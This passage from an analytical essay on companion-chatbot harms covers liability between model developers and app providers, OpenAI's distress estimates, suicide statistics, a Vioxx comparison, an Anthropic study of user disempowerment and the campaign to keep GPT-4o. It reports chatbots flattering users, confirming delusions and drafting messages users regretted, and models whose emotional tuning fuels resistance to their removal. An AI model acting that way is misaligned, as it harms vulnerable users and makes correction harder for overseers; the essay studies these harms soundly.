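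An app provider that rents access to a model is in between. In 2021 the programmer Jason Rohrer ran a service on GPT-3 that let people build their own chatbots, including imitations of the dead. OpenAI asked him to add monitoring and limit what users could create, and it cut off his access when he refused. A developer that hosts its model can enforce conditions on companion apps this way. But it may not know what a persona says to users unless it reads the conversations.

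The EU's rules for general-purpose models rarely apply to companion chatbot providers. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning a companion takes far less, so a provider could make a model with systemic risk act like a possessive girlfriend without taking on those duties.

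Companies can also change where their models come from. Character.AI trained its own model while Sewell Setzer was using the app, but in August 2024 it announced that it would rely more on models from other companies. Users might not have noticed the change. A duty on whoever offers the app would have continued through it, whereas a tier attached to the old model would have lapsed with that model.

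Product liability law has long divided responsibility in this way. A component supplier is generally liable if the component was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into a product that was defective as a result. Conway allowed Garcia to pursue Google partly on the second ground. Under the same rule, EleutherAI would probably not be liable, because it had no part in designing Chai's app, and Chai would find it hard to shift liability to its supplier.

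This seems a sensible division for legislation too. The provider would answer for the finished product, and the developer for tendencies it built in and for any product it helped to design. Virginia's House bill named both developers and deployers but did not specify in detail the duties of each. The division works less well when the provider is a small foreign firm with no assets, since a family may then have nobody worth suing. It fails when someone builds his own companion from an open model, because he is both provider and user. The only outside party that might still act is the website where he found the model.

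## Whether many individual harms add up to a severe risk

The four deaths in the known cases are far fewer than the thousands that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts as severe harm. But ChatGPT alone has more than a billion users, and a small added risk to each could produce a large total without any single disastrous event. Some people would keep relational harms out of capability tiers because no such event occurs, which is justified only if the scattered harms are few or there is a good reason to treat them differently from concentrated ones.

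### How many users show signs of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT users show possible signs of serious trouble in a given week. Platformer used those shares to calculate totals, based on more than 800 million weekly users. By December 2026, weekly users had passed 1.2 billion, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The last column of the table applies the 2025 shares to this newer figure.

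| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Out of 800 million | Out of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The shares may have changed since 2025, because both the models and their users have, but newer figures are hard to find. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still relied on the old share in August. OpenAI's first report on teenagers, described in 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), gives figures for time spent on ChatGPT rather than distress. Teenagers used it for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch.

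The table's rows can't be added together, since the same person may show more than one sign. The 0.15% for suicide is a share of users, although Fraser and colleagues describe it as a share of interactions. OpenAI found signs of suicidal thinking in about 0.05% of messages. It accepts some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases, so the true numbers could be well below those in the table. They could also be higher if the system misses many people.

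### Distress and harm caused

Even a perfect count of people in distress would not measure how many of them a chatbot had harmed. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are thinking about suicide, whether or not they have ever used a chatbot. OpenAI's 1.2 million would include people ChatGPT helped, for example by persuading them to call a relative, as well as people it discouraged from calling.

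Sophie Rottenberg's death shows how hard it can be to tell whether a chatbot harmed a suicidal user. Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, a friend found nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations with a ChatGPT therapist persona called Harry. Neither her parents nor her human therapist had known she was suicidal. According to NPR, ChatGPT had recommended a crisis line, but her mother believes the chatbot kept her from opening up to anyone else. If her mother is right, a chatbot that never said anything harmful could still have done harm by being easier to talk to than a person. But Rottenberg might have told nobody even without the chatbot, and a weekly count of suicidal users would include her either way.

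Severity depends on the number of excess deaths, meaning deaths that would not have happened without the chatbot. The World Health Organization estimates that about 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 108,000 of 1.2 billion people would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. This is only a rough guide, because ChatGPT's users aren't a cross-section of humanity. If ChatGPT raised the rate by 2%, it would cause about 2,160 extra deaths a year, enough to reach OpenAI's "thousands", while a 2% reduction would prevent as many.

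Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. National suicide rates often change by more than 2% from one year to the next for other reasons, so an effect of this size could go unnoticed. The calculation shows that a severe total is compatible with everything researchers have observed so far, including trials that found no effect on the average user, though it doesn't show that chatbots cause thousands of deaths.

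### How medicine counts scattered harm

Medicines regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004 after a trial in which patients taking it had about 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years, compared with about 0.8 among those taking a placebo. A doctor treating one patient's heart attack couldn't have known that Vioxx had caused it, because heart attacks are common. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States.

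The drug Vioxx would probably never have qualified as a severe risk under a rule that counts only single incidents, such as the one in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, because patients fell ill at different times and places. But the harm had one cause, which one company could remove, and that is a better reason to add the cases together than their timing. A chatbot update is similar, since it reaches millions of homes at once.

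Drug regulators, however, don't simply add up injuries; they compare patients who took a drug with similar patients who didn't, and weigh the extra harm against the benefit. Vioxx relieved pain, but so did other drugs that posed less risk to the heart. Chatbots might be compared with a better-behaved model, much as Knox and colleagues suggest for companion chatbots.

The method is also harder to apply to software. Vioxx was the same chemical in 2004 as in 1999, whereas a company may change its chatbot several times a year. By the time a three-year trial ended, the company would have replaced the version tested.

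### What Anthropic found in 1.5 million conversations

Harms other than death might also add up. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that AI was weakening people's hold on their own beliefs, values and choices, which the paper calls "disempowerment". The researchers, several of them at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025.

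A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as those about purely technical work. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of potential harm. In reality distortion, the chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information. In value judgment distortion, the user lets the chatbot decide what is right. In action distortion, the user hands over personal decisions, for instance by sending a partner whatever the chatbot drafts. The researchers saw only summaries, to protect users' privacy.

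Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 daily conversations with severe potential for reality distortion and 300,000 with signs of severe vulnerability.

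Those figures measure risk, but the researchers also looked for evidence that the harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users had apparently adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, and one summary includes the phrase "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because users who regret a message may not return to the chatbot and say so.

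The ratings are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Opus's ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a model that rated every moderate case as severe would pass it. The study also assessed each conversation separately, so it couldn't show whether anyone became more dependent over months.

The results matter for companionship even though Claude is a general-purpose chatbot. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Claude distorted users' view of reality most often through flattering validation. The harm appeared to have occurred more often when emotional attachment was strong, although this is a correlation. Users also rated the risky conversations more favorably than usual,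 so a company that trained on their ratings could make the problem worse.

It is hard to know how much harm these numbers represent in total, because thousands of regretted text messages don't amount to a death, and a framework that measures severity in deaths and dollars has no obvious way to count them.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a more ambitious argument that avoids this problem because it concerns a whole society in which many people defer to AI. The paper argues that as AI replaces people in the economy and in culture, human influence over both will shrink, even if no single step is a disaster. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, and they may stop doing so when they no longer need it.

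Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, connect it to their own findings. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before competing with AI alone. If the humans in these teams have handed over their judgement to the AI, and the teams still win because they are faster, important work will increasingly reflect values that nobody chose.

The study of Claude supports only the first step, that some people hand over their judgement, and it found this at low rates. The later steps are forecasts about competition, and they could come true without anyone becoming attached to a chatbot. For example, a company can replace its accountants with software that nobody is attached to. Attachment would matter mainly if it made people less willing to take control back.

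### The campaign to save GPT-4o

There is some evidence that attachment to a model can lead users to oppose its removal. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested under the slogan #keep4o. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared the old model to a friend and "cried all morning". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that the backlash led OpenAI to temporarily bring GPT-4o back for paying users. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal.

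The users' resistance matters to the argument that a developer can always fix relational harm later. GPT-4o's successors did better on OpenAI's tests of emotional reliance, so the users were resisting a product that was safer by OpenAI's measure. The pressure on OpenAI's managers came from these users, without the model itself having to persuade the managers as in the scenario Mowshowitz feared.

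But users also objected for reasons other than attachment. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign and found signs of a relationship with the model in 402 of them, or 27%. Other posts were about work. People had spent months learning how to get good results from GPT-4o, and its sudden removal disrupted their businesses. Customers make similar complaints about other discontinued software, which people don't usually treat as a safety problem.

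The campaign was also organised to some degree. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classed 6,262 posts, about 11% of a larger collection, as mainly concerned with collective action. This suggests political energy, though people who post about a campaign are much more committed than the average user.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, so the campaign delayed the company by about six months. OpenAI had commercial reasons to please paying customers and no emergency forcing it to act. If GPT-4o had been helping people make weapons, the company would surely have switched it off despite the protests. The episode is good evidence that attachment can make a correction harder but weak evidence that it could prevent one, although a government facing millions of attached voters might find a correction harder to make than OpenAI did.

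### The risk of diluting the tiers

Defenders of narrow tiers can reply that this way of counting has no natural limit. With a billion users, almost any ordinary flaw will eventually injure thousands of people. Slightly wrong advice about medicine doses or bad advice about debt could do so. A company that listed every such flaw as a severe risk would lose the focus that a narrow list is meant to protect.

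A framework could borrow limits from medicine and count only excess harm from one identifiable cause, such as a particular model, over a fixed period, such as a year. The painkiller Vioxx would meet those conditions, but most everyday chatbot mistakes probably would not, because people also get bad advice from websites and relatives.

It is harder to assess whether adding relational harms to the tiers would divert effort from weapons risks. It wouldn't necessarily take specialists away, since a psychologist who studies dependence could do little about pathogens. But executives' attention and testing time before a release are more limited, and work on both kinds of risk would need them.

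The two risks also call for different standards of evidence, a difficulty that more money wouldn't solve. A company has to act on a plausible pandemic scenario because the first case may be the disaster, whereas scattered harms leave cases that researchers can count. Using the pandemic standard for both would restrict companion chatbots on the basis of speculation, and using the Vioxx standard for both would delay action on pathogens until people had died. This is a good reason to have different rules for the two risks, but not to have weaker rules for scattered harm. Governments use different methods to monitor the side effects of medicines and to prepare for biological attacks, and they treat both as serious.

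### What would decide the matter

Excess deaths would be the clearest evidence. Coroners could routinely ask about chatbot use, and researchers could compare people who died with similar people who didn't, although reverse causation would remain a problem. Changes that a company imposes on everyone are more useful because they don't depend on each user's state of mind. GPT-4o disappeared for all its users at about the same time, so researchers with access to health records could compare how the rate of crises changed among those users and among people who used other models.

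Lasting loss of function is a broader measure and could settle the question sooner. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes grave injury, which might cover a psychotic illness that leaves someone unable to work. For 2,000 such injuries to come from the 560,000 people in the 2025 estimate, ChatGPT would have to cause a lasting illness in about 1 in 280 of them. That rate is not absurd, but no study has measured it. A study would have to follow people for a year or more after the first signs and find out whether they had returned to work or school.

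Whether relational harm belongs in a tier may depend most on whether it can be reversed, because a harm that a company can undo leaves time for ordinary fixes. The evidence so far is mixed. Someone who misses GPT-4o for a few weeks and then calls a friend has recovered. But most users in Anthropic's study who had adopted a distorted belief still expressed it when the conversation ended, and retraining the model would not correct their beliefs.

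Recovery also depends on somebody noticing the problem. In October 2026 the nonprofit Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT's teen mode often alerted parents late, or not at all, when test accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that most of the tests had probably ended before the parental controls became active, which can take several hours. According to Common Sense Media, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), the only accounts that triggered an alert had weeks of such conversations.
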